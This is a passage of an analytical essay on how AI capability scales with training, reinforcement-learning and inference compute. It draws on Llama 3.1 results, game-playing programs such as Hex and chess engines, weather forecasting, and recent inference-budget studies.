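The re-fitted loss curve from the previous section suggests that Meta was still gaining from larger models. With 15 trillion tokens, the curve's data penalty is only 0.031 nats. Its size penalty falls from 0.173 nats at 8 billion parameters to 0.081 at 70 billion and 0.044 at 405 billion, so added size was still removing much of the reducible loss. Meta estimated from its own scaling experiments that the optimum for its largest budget was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what it used.

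The small models were the badly proportioned ones. Meta deliberately trained them on far more text than was efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. By the re-fitted curve, a model with the best balance of size and text could have matched the predicted loss of the 8-billion model with about a fifth of its compute, and that of the 70-billion model with about three fifths. Counting only that much compute for each model lowers the two rates to about 7.0 and 3.5 ECI points per tenfold increase. The second is still half the first. Fixed training text therefore explains little of the slowdown, and it may make the family's overall slope look too steep. (The curve's constants come from DeepMind's models and text, so they may not fit Meta's exactly.)

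Noise is a better explanation. A straight line from the smallest Llama 3.1 model to the largest would put the 70-billion-parameter model at 122.8, well inside its confidence interval. Meta had also released Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters three months earlier, and Epoch AI's scores for that pair differ by only 6.2 points, compared with 10.1 for the Llama 3.1 pair. In the Llama 2 family, the 34-billion model scores slightly below the 13-billion one, but Touvron and colleagues found the larger model ahead in seven of eight groups of tests, all except math, so the index probably has the order wrong.

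But the slowdown also appears in Meta's own test results, which do not depend on how Epoch AI combines benchmarks. The next table shows how much each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer.

| Test | Scores at 8, 70 and 405 billion | Odds multiplied by, 8 to 70 billion | Odds multiplied by, 70 to 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 48.3%, 66.4%, 73.3% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
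| MATH (competition problems) | 51.9%, 68.0%, 73.8% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 84.5%, 95.1%, 96.8% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 72.6%, 80.5%, 89.0% | 1.6 | 2.4 |

Gains are smaller at the top on three of the four tests and larger on the programming test. Random error in the index can't fully explain that pattern.

Meta's training methods offer another possible explanation. After a model has learned to predict text, developers post-train it to follow instructions and to improve skills such as coding. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones during this stage. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the low Llama 3.1 slope but could not explain it, since as far as they knew Meta had not distilled the smaller models (trained them to imitate a larger one). Help from the largest model during post-training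 could have had a similar effect, flattening the line by raising the smaller models' scores without adding to their compute count. To produce a bend, it would have to help the 70-billion model more than the 8-billion one. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the 70-billion model did gain 2.9 ECI points while the 8-billion model lost 1.0, but both changes are within the noise.

Finally, returns to compute may have started to fall somewhere above 10^25 operations. The Llama 3.1 results are only weak evidence of this decline, because noise and the use of the largest model to improve the smaller ones could together produce the same figures. Even if the trend on the ECI does bend, the same results might form a straight line on another scale.

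### Attainable scores at a given compute

Families contain few models, but there are thousands of models that companies and hobbyists have made by post-training someone else's. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, use about 7,000 of them to ask what score a developer could reasonably reach with a given amount of compute. For each of six tests, they fit an S-shaped curve:

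attainable score = y0 + L × σ(a + β × log10(F))

F is the compute used to train the original model, before post-training. The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1, so the score rises from a floor of y0 to a ceiling of y0 + L.

The curve estimates the 98th percentile, the score that only 2% of models with that much compute should beat. The fitting procedure penalizes each point a model scores above the curve 49 times as heavily as each point a model scores below it. Zhang and colleagues chose this percentile over the best score because a single unusual model can set a record. For example, a one-billion-parameter model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next best model with the same origin scored 36%. The best score also tends to rise simply because more people try.

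At 10^24 operations, the fitted curves give attainable scores of 83% on an instruction-following test, 54% on hard competition math and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

To test whether the curves predict later models, Zhang and colleagues divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the curves to each period and checked them against the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The main exception was math, where more models than expected beat the curve. In a separate analysis by model size, the attainable math score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

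This result is useful for someone planning a model in the near future, but the test is easier than it sounds, because a curve set so high that every model fell below it would miss the intended 98% by only two points. A flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve. On the measure that also penalizes a curve for being too high, the S-curve's error was about a fifth smaller than the flat line's. Zhang and colleagues checked only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so the test does not show how well the curves predict larger runs.

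Meta tried a longer extrapolation when it planned Llama 3. It trained small models with up to 10^22 operations and fitted a line relating the logarithm of compute to the probability they gave to correct answers. It then fitted an S-curve relating that probability to accuracy, adding data from the larger Llama 2 models. Meta used the two fits to predict the 405-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, at nearly 4,000 times the compute of the largest small run. The prediction was only slightly too low. However, the model scored 96.9% after post-training, and a forecast so close to the maximum score is unlikely to be far off.

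### How S-curves add up to a straight line

The same models can have an ability score that rises steadily with compute and test scores that level off. Suppose ability rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute, and the score on a test is a logistic function of ability minus the test's difficulty. The test score is then a logistic function of log compute, which is an S-curve. A harder test has the same curve, shifted toward higher compute.

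In the next table, each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of ability and multiplies the odds of success on every test by five.

| Training compute | Ability | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0 | 50% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 10^23 | 1 | 83% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 10^24 | 2 | 96% | 50% | 4% |
| 10^25 | 3 | 99.2% | 83% | 17% |
| 10^26 | 4 | 99.8% | 96% | 50% |

By 10^24 operations of training compute, progress looks nearly complete on an easy test and barely started on a hard one. A scale that combines three tests of different difficulty relies, at each level of ability, on whichever test still separates the models. Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks in this way.

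The arithmetic shows that ability could rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but only tests of models can show whether it does. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, fitted ability and difficulty using 6,612 saved copies of language models and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. They used the probability that a model gave to the right choice, which changes more smoothly than a count of right and wrong answers. Ability rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute, although the definition of the ability score didn't require it to. Each question had its own S-curve, and averaging these curves gave the predicted score on the whole benchmark.

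Zhang and colleagues looked for common factors behind the six tests' scores. Three factors accounted for about 95% of the variation, but only the largest clearly rose with compute. This further supports using a single ability score to measure returns to compute, but it also means that models differ in ways that extra compute does not seem to affect.

The straight line can still bend for reasons unrelated to ability. For example, Ho and colleagues' formula doesn't account for mistakes in a test's answer key. If these limit everyone to 95%, a model at 94% has almost reached the limit, but the formula treats it as having room to improve. Better models would then seem to gain little from more compute. New, harder tests reduce the problem if older models take them too.

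### Errors that distort the slope

Comparing models from different families usually makes returns look too high. The largest LLaMA model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model are about the same size, but Meta used 11.5 times as much compute to train the newer one. It scores 15.8 ECI points higher, which implies 14.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, a steeper slope than either family has on its own. Part of the gain came from better data and methods. When Ho and colleagues pooled every model with a compute estimate, the slope rose from 0.168 to 0.22, and they consider the higher figure biased because it also reflects such improvements.

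Differences between developers also make the comparison less clear. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), training compute explains 32% of the variation in performance across all models, and the developer's identity explains 14% to 34%, depending on which models are sampled. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, account for this by giving each model family its own starting level, so that a family with good data or methods doesn't distort the estimated effect of size and training text. They assume that this effect is the same in every family. The steepest Llama slope is two thirds higher than the shallowest, which raises some doubt about that assumption.

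Distilled models, by contrast, lower the estimate. A small model trained on a large model's answers benefits from the large model's compute, which isn't counted in the small model's total. Suppose the true gain is 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, and one model used ten times as much compute as another. If distillation adds 4 points to the smaller model's score, the measured gain is only 8. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled. Including them added a fourth family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15, and lowered the average only slightly, to 0.1625. But developers often don't disclose distillation, and many recent models learn partly from AI-written text, which raises the same problem.

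The most serious weakness of the main estimate is that it uses only three model families, all from one company. Their training compute ranges from about 4 × 10^22 to 4 × 10^25 operations, and GPT-6 Astra used 26 times the top of that range. If the three families were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average slope across all families would be about 0.06 to 0.27. Getting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 without better methods could then take anywhere from 1.7 to about 7 orders of magnitude more compute.

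## Comparing with games, weather forecasting and other fields with longer records

The language-model slopes come from a dozen models covering about three orders of magnitude of compute. By comparison, chess programmers have increased their computing power by about eight orders of magnitude since 1957, and American weather forecasters by nearly twelve. In small board games, researchers can measure how far a program is from perfect play, which nobody can do for most of the work that language models do.

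### Learning to play Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped grid, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex using DeepMind's AlphaZero method. Each network learns entirely by playing against itself. It proposes moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network then trains on the improved moves.

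The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, small enough for an existing program, MoHex, to play perfectly. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the networks at different stages of training, had them play one another, and calculated Elo ratings with perfect play fixed at zero.

The best rating for a given amount of training compute followed the same pattern on every board. It stayed near the level of random play at first, then rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and stopped at perfect play. For the rising part, Jones fitted

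Elo = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × n − 4,400

where C is training compute in operations and n is the width of the board. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 points. Each extra row and column costs 430 points, and winning them back takes about seven times the compute. By this formula, perfect play takes about 10^11 operations on a 3×3 board and 10^16 on a 9×9 board. Curves fitted only to the smaller boards predicted the larger ones well, so Jones could extrapolate to harder problems as well as to larger networks.

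Jones's rule of thumb for the slope is that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. A simple model gives the same odds if each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. In this model, playing strength is proportional to compute, and the Elo rating to the logarithm of compute. Jones thought the match might be a coincidence, and it is only approximate, since 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute implies that a player with twice the compute wins about 70% of the time.

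Jones also varied how many positions the networks searched before each move. On the 9×9 board, ten times the training compute let a player search about one-fifteenth as many positions and keep the same rating. This surprised Jones, who had expected extra compute to help much more during play than during training, perhaps because a search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play in every position.

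### Other games learned from scratch

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) applied the AlphaZero method to Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game in which players rotate a quarter of the board after each move. Elo ratings again rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute until the players were close to perfect. In both games, each tenfold increase in compute added about 220 points, less than half of Jones's figure.

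Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference. It may come from the games themselves, or from Jones making the networks both deeper and wider while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. They also left most training settings untuned and warned that tuning could change the slope.

The language-model results look fairly ordinary next to these. Between the Llama 3.1 models, each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.4 to 3.8, depending on the test and the pair of models. If we treat the test as an opponent, that is a gain of about 60 to 230 Elo points. The comparison is loose, because Elo points are not equivalent across games and tests.

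Gains can also stop for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that playing strength in checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds around a board, rose with network size up to a point and then fell. In Oware, networks trained with different settings earned higher ratings, so the original ones had not reached perfect play. In both games, many different lines of play converge on a fairly small set of endings, so late positions turn up unusually often in the training data. The larger networks became better at these endings and worse at the early positions that matter more for winning. Someone who saw only the ratings could easily mistake this training problem for the limit of the game.

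### Chess engines and the effect of draws

A traditional chess program that considers b moves at each turn and looks d turns ahead examines about b^d positions, so its depth grows with the logarithm of its speed. If each extra turn of depth adds the same number of Elo points, its Elo rating also grows logarithmically with speed.

Tests of the chess machine Belle around 1980 suggested a gain of about 250 rating points for each extra turn it searched ahead, or 100 for each doubling of speed, with smaller gains at higher levels. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, planned on 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

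More recent tests show the gain shrinking as programs improve. In its *time odds matches*, the chess programming site rebel13.nl had 11 programs play copies of themselves that had twice as long to think. The table shows the Elo gain from each doubling for four of them.

| Program (approximate rating) | 1 to 2 seconds a move | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds | Draws, first and last match |
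|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 (2,700) | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 39%, 44% |
| Clover 2.4 (3,200) | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 58%, 69% |
| Stockfish 11 (3,500) | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 65%, 76% |
| Stockfish 14 (3,700) | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 84%, 89% |

With sixteen times as much thinking time, the chess program Fruit gained about 470 Elo points, while Stockfish 14, the strongest program in the test, gained only 112. Much of this difference comes from draws. Stockfish's developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly better but scores only 58.5%, which corresponds to a lead of 60 Elo points. Without the draws, its 19 to 2 record would correspond to a lead of about 390.

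The same calculation changes the first column of the table. With two seconds a move instead of one, Stockfish 14 won about 13% of its games and lost 3%, while Fruit won 48% and lost 13%. Without the draws, the gain is about 290 points for Stockfish 14 and 225 for Fruit, so the stronger program no longer gains less. The figure for Stockfish 14 depends on relatively few decisive games and varies a lot between matches. But Adam Hair reported in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* that leaving out draws also made the decline in gains much smaller for another program, Gaviota.

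Whether the returns have diminished depends on what people want from the program. More thinking time barely changes Stockfish 14's results, so the returns have diminished for people who care about match scores. But draws hide much of the difference in how well a copy plays when it has more time, just as a maximum of 100% hides differences between models on an easy test.

The choice of opening positions matters for the same reason. Stockfish's *Useful data* reports that, with the same thinking time, version 17 beat version 14 by 72 Elo points from balanced openings and by 164 from openings that favored one side. The project therefore also uses a measure based on pairs of games, in which the programs play the same opening from both sides. On that measure the leads were 205 and 221, respectively.

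### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked for the same relation outside games. They collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of compute.

| Field | Measure | Change per tenfold increase in compute | Variation explained | Data points |
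|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points higher | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points higher | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, three days ahead | Temperature error | 0.33°F lower | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points higher | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration at BP | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

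For chess and Go, they measured how fast the machine ran during play, so these slopes describe returns to inference rather than training.

Thompson and colleagues conclude from the fourth column that computing power has usually mattered at least as much as everything else combined. The percentages cannot support that conclusion, because they measure only how closely the data follow the line. Programmers also improved their methods over the same years, so fitting one line to old and new programs attributes both kinds of progress to compute. Pooling old and new language models causes the same problem. Thompson and colleagues partly concede this when they say the estimate implicitly includes the new algorithms needed to use the extra power.

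The error can be large in chess. The regression leaves only 12% of the variation to be explained by factors other than compute. But in *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) ran a modern program at reduced speeds and found that it could have played at Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. To reach that level, Deep Blue had needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Hippke estimated that better software was worth two to three orders of magnitude of compute, which is 480 to 730 Elo points at the slope in the table.

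There is better evidence that compute causes at least some of the improvement. The US weather agency, NOAA, tests the value of a faster computer before it buys one. For example, it can let a forecast that normally has to finish in one hour run for two, and check whether the result is more accurate.

The quality of the data varies a good deal. The weather series covers 45 years, during which the average error of a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8°F to 3.0°F. For proteins, Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers and could work out the compute for only five entries, including both versions of DeepMind's AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 used a new method as well as more compute, so the method probably accounts for much of the slope. The oil result is the weakest. It covers one company, because the data for three others were too sparse or implausible, and it depends on first adjusting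 for a decline of 14 percentage points a year as the easier sites ran out.

Thompson and colleagues describe the relation as logarithmic, but they also fitted power laws, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11. The power laws explained slightly less of the variation than the logarithmic fits did in weather and chess, and more in Go. The exponents for chess and Go were both 0.05, the same as in Kaplan and colleagues' formula for language-model loss. This match is meaningless because moving the arbitrary zero of the Elo scale would change the exponent.

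A temperature error has a true zero, so the choice of formula matters. From an error of 3.0°F, the straight line reaches a perfect forecast after nine more orders of magnitude of compute, while the power law still leaves an error of 1.4°F. The 45 years of forecast errors, during which computing power grew by about eight orders of magnitude, barely distinguish the two formulas.

### When a new method moves the curve

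Traditional weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Halving the size of the boxes in all three dimensions takes about eight times the compute. Forecasters would like boxes one kilometer wide, with more detail in each. Thompson and colleagues say this would need about 2,000 times as much compute. On their fitted line, that increase would reduce the error by about 1.1°F.

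Their weather data end in 2017, before learned models changed how forecasters use compute. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which its developers described in *Science* in 2023, learned from 39 years of past weather instead of calculating the physics. It beat the leading European physics-based model on about 90% of the measures they tested, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single AI chip, while the physics-based model needed a supercomputer. A fair count of GraphCast's compute would also include its training, and perhaps the physics-based models that helped reconstruct the past weather it learned from. Even so, each new forecast now takes far less compute than the old curve would suggest.

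Chess had a similar change in 2020, when Stockfish 12 began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. Computer Chess Index (2026), which rates successive versions on the same processor, shows a gain of 168 points over Stockfish 11 in games with about eight seconds per side, the largest from one release to the next on its list. According to *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, the version with the network could match the old one while examining a sixteenth as many positions. Each position took about twice as long to evaluate, so matching the old version took about an eighth of the computing time.

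The value of a new method can depend on how much compute the program has, and on whether the improvement is measured in compute or in match results. Stockfish's developers found that version 14 needed about six times as much time as version 17 to play equally well in ten-second games, and about 16 times as much in one-minute games. (The second figure is an extrapolation, because version 14 still lost with eight times as much time, the most they tested.) But version 17's lead from balanced openings fell from 108 Elo points in the ten-second games to 72 in the one-minute games.

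Large improvements in method have not usually produced sudden jumps in the overall record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to more than ten years of normal progress in the rating of the best chess program between 1984 and 2018. The largest jump it notes, in 2008, was equal to four years of normal progress.

### Ceilings set by the task

Perfect play sets a maximum for chess ratings, and the computer scientist Ed Felten showed how to estimate it in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018). If a program plays half its games without a mistake, it should score half the points in those games against a perfect opponent, and so at least 25% overall, even if it loses all the others. A player who scores 25% is about 190 Elo points weaker than its opponent, so perfect play can be at most about 190 points above this program.

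Felten cited research that put the maximum chess rating at around 3,600, when the best programs were at 3,400 to 3,500. He expected progress to level off within a few years, which was too early. Between Stockfish 9, released the next month, and Stockfish 18 in January 2026, Computer Chess Index shows gains of 470 points in its shortest games and 268 in its longest. Stockfish 19 then added up to 44 more. The argument that a ceiling exists is still sound, but a program's mistakes are hard to count when no one can play well enough to check them.

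The other fields have limits too. A protein prediction cannot score above 100, and AlphaFold 2 already scored about 92. The success rate of oil wells cannot exceed 100%, and more computing cannot find oil where there is none. Weather forecasts depend on measurements of the present weather, and small errors in those measurements lead to larger errors in forecasts for later dates.

These ceilings can be far below any physical limit on computing. Perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board takes about 10^16 operations, eleven orders of magnitude fewer than the training run for GPT-6 Astra, and more compute can't improve on it. A larger board raises the ceiling only slowly. If Jones's formula held that far, 17 more orders of magnitude of compute would allow perfect play on a board of about 29×29.

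## Measuring the returns to reinforcement learning and inference compute

Most of the slopes measured so far for language models come from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can also use compute after pre-training in four main ways.

One way to use more compute is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems or programs that must pass tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, a program grades them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If all the attempts succeed or all of them fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. The other three use inference compute. A trained model can reason for longer before it answers, try again within the same run, or make many separate attempts from which one answer is selected.

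| Way of spending compute | Horizontal axis of the returns curve | Vertical axis |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Operations or GPU-hours spent on it so far | Average success on problems kept out of training |
| Longer reasoning | Tokens written per answer | Share of problems answered correctly |
| Repeated attempts in one run | Total tokens used in the run | Share of problems solved by that point |
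| Parallel attempts | Number of separate attempts | Share of problems with at least one correct attempt, or with a correct answer selected |

The horizontal axis is nearly always logarithmic.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

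If each attempt has a probability p of 1% of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.3% after 500. When p is small, reaching a 50% chance takes about 0.69 / p attempts, which is 69 attempts when p is 1% and about 6,900 when p is 0.01%.

Raising the chance of solving a single problem from 5% to 95% takes only about 60 times as many attempts. A benchmark score rises much more slowly because the problems differ in difficulty. The table shows a test with five equal groups of problems, each ten times harder than the last.

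| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% | 2% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 15% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 93% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve another group of problems and adds about 20 percentage points, so returns are logarithmic across the whole test even though they aren't on any single problem. If the difficulties were spread evenly over ten orders of magnitude instead of five, each tenfold increase would add about 10 points. If the model had no chance of solving some problems, the curve would level off below 100%. The slope therefore depends on the mix of problems as well as on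 the model.

The average success rate predicts this curve poorly. The average in the table is 2.2%, from which the formula would predict 89% after 100 attempts, but the true figure is 35%. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result after n attempts depends mainly on problems whose success rate is around 1/n.

Repeated attempts at a problem can produce the same kind of chart as a reasoning model. Forethought's essay on log-x charts compares OpenAI's o1 with *Large Language Monkeys*, an experiment that ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best attempt. The results rose in a nearly straight line between about 20% and 80%, much like o1's. Ord guessed that o1 was better than brute force, but outsiders could not check because OpenAI had left the numbers off the horizontal axis. A steeper line or a higher plateau would have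 been better evidence of progress than a line further to the left, because a leftward shift only reduces the compute needed by a constant factor.

### Selecting the right answer

The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but a user also needs to know which attempt is correct. If p is 1%, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct answer, but an answer picked from them at random is correct only 1% of the time. Taking the most common answer helps only if the correct answer turns up more often than any particular wrong one.

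A program's tests or a proof checker can find the correct attempt, but small errors in a checker matter a great deal on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then

p / (p + 0.01 × (1 − p))

Suppose a model answers a problem correctly with probability p on each attempt, and a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers and nearly all correct ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is then 92% when p is 10%, 50% when p is 1%, and only 1% when p is 0.01%. More attempts produce more accepted answers without changing these shares. To make use of thousands of attempts, a developer therefore needs a checker whose rate of accepting wrong answers is lower than p.

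In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) estimated how much perfect selection among models and repeated attempts could improve accuracy. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. Choosing the best model for each question would have removed 54% of the errors made by each benchmark's top model, and choosing among repeated attempts as well would have removed 82%. The second figure is an upper bound because it assumes a judge that makes no mistakes and costs nothing to run. They also corrected for the fact that the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high by chance, which had inflated accuracy by up to 8.7%.

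### The UK AI Security Institute's tests of large budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of inference budgets. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and covers 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The study tested six of them on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. It also reused the institute's earlier results on two security benchmarks, one with ten models and the other with five.

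Each run had a budget of 5 million to 100 million tokens, including text the model reread. On the five main benchmarks, the budgets were up to three orders of magnitude larger than usual. When a run grew too long for a model to read at once, the model summarized its earlier work and continued. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended early if a separate model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. On the main benchmarks, each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its submissions were correct and five times without.

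The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the full one. Where the usual budget is a range, the table uses the top of it. The last column is the gain divided by the number of orders of magnitude between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Points gained | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
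| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose little because its full budget was only 1.4 times the usual one. All six models were still improving when they reached the full budget. On HealthBench, all six had leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as level if it rises by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling.

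In the security tests, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on a set of 71 separate tasks, and three of five were still improving at 100 million tokens on one long exercise. The other two, the oldest and the newest, had leveled off, the oldest probably because it had reached the limit of its ability and the newest probably because it had already completed most of the steps.

Newer models generally achieved more with a large inference budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while most later models kept improving as the budget grew, although the sample had only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models. Across the benchmarks, newer models solved harder tasks and, except on HealthBench, solved them more consistently. They used clearly fewer tokens per solved task on only four of six benchmarks. A test with a small fixed budget can therefore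 understate how much models have improved.

Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Submissions after the first added 25 points when models learned whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they did not. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains were 16 and 13 points, and on the other three benchmarks the difference was not statistically significant. Even the results without feedback depend on some outside help, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered most results, especially on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

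McFadyen and colleagues also divided the same total budget among ten shorter runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. This raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench (success meant beating the median score). Success rates on the other three benchmarks rose by only 3 to 6 points. HealthBench results therefore plateau when a single run is made longer, but not when the budget is split among separate attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

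### False plateaus and unequal budgets

A returns curve also flattens when a limit in the test ends runs early. If a run is limited to one hour or 50 steps, a larger token budget can't help once the model reaches that limit, and the chart looks the same as it would if the model could make no further progress. Testers can distinguish the two causes by recording why each run ended and repeating some runs with a higher limit.

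McFadyen and colleagues recorded why runs ended. Without feedback, about a third of TerminalBench runs used all 10 million tokens, so the budget cut off work in progress. On HealthBench, every run without feedback ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers. A larger budget would not have changed those results, but different prompting or a different stopping rule might have.

Comparing models at different budgets can cause the opposite mistake. OpenAI's o3, presented in December 2024, scored 76% to 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people, while the released version of o1 had scored 25% to 32%. But Forethought points out that the two never ran at the same cost. The cheaper o3 setting used over ten times as much inference compute as the cheapest o1 setting, and the more expensive one used over 1,000 times as much. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark.

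The more expensive setting cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3. In a later thread, Ord (2025) noted that a revised chart had raised the estimate for the cheaper setting from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and inferred that the estimate for the more expensive setting had risen to $30,000.

A fair comparison tests two models over overlapping ranges of compute. At any score both models reach, the distance between their curves shows how much less compute the better one needs.

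### Ord's comparison of reinforcement learning and inference

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) uses OpenAI's charts to estimate how quickly scores rise with inference compute and with reinforcement learning compute. In the o1 charts, increasing inference compute by about two orders of magnitude raised the score on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, from about 20% to 80%. A similar increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. A later chart covering o1 and o3 fits this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude.

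Percentages are an awkward scale for this, but converting them to odds leaves the pattern intact.

| Curve | Compute multiplied by | AIME score | Odds multiplied by, per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 | 20% to 80% | 4.0 |
| o1, reinforcement learning | 100 | 33% to 66% | 2.0 |
| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 26% to 88% | 2.1 |

Ord then asked how much more reinforcement learning compute would match one step in the GPT series, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pre-training compute. He treated that increase as worth about 1,000 times as much inference compute, or three orders of magnitude. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, so it would need six, or a million times as much compute.

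This estimate is fragile because it multiplies two rough exchange rates. In Jones's experiments with Hex, ten times the training was equivalent to about 15 times the search, so 100 times the training was equivalent to about 225 times the search. With that figure, the same calculation gives about 50,000. Measured in odds, the gap between reinforcement learning and pre-training also seems smaller, since reinforcement learning's factor of two is within the range of 1.4 to 3.8 for the Llama 3.1 models. However, reinforcement learning may do worse on other work, because AIME is the kind of test that suits it best.

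The slopes for reinforcement learning and inference compute are also hard to separate, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use longer reasoning. Ord (2025) compared one reasoning model with its predecessor and credited longer reasoning with 82%, 63% and 92% of the gains on three benchmarks. But the model could not have used the extra tokens nearly as well without the training.

Ord's argument about total training compute is stronger. The first reasoning models used so little reinforcement learning that it added only about 1% to the total. Ten times as much would have added only about 10%. But once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Increasing reinforcement learning a millionfold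 from there would multiply total training compute by about 500,000.

### S-curves in reinforcement learning

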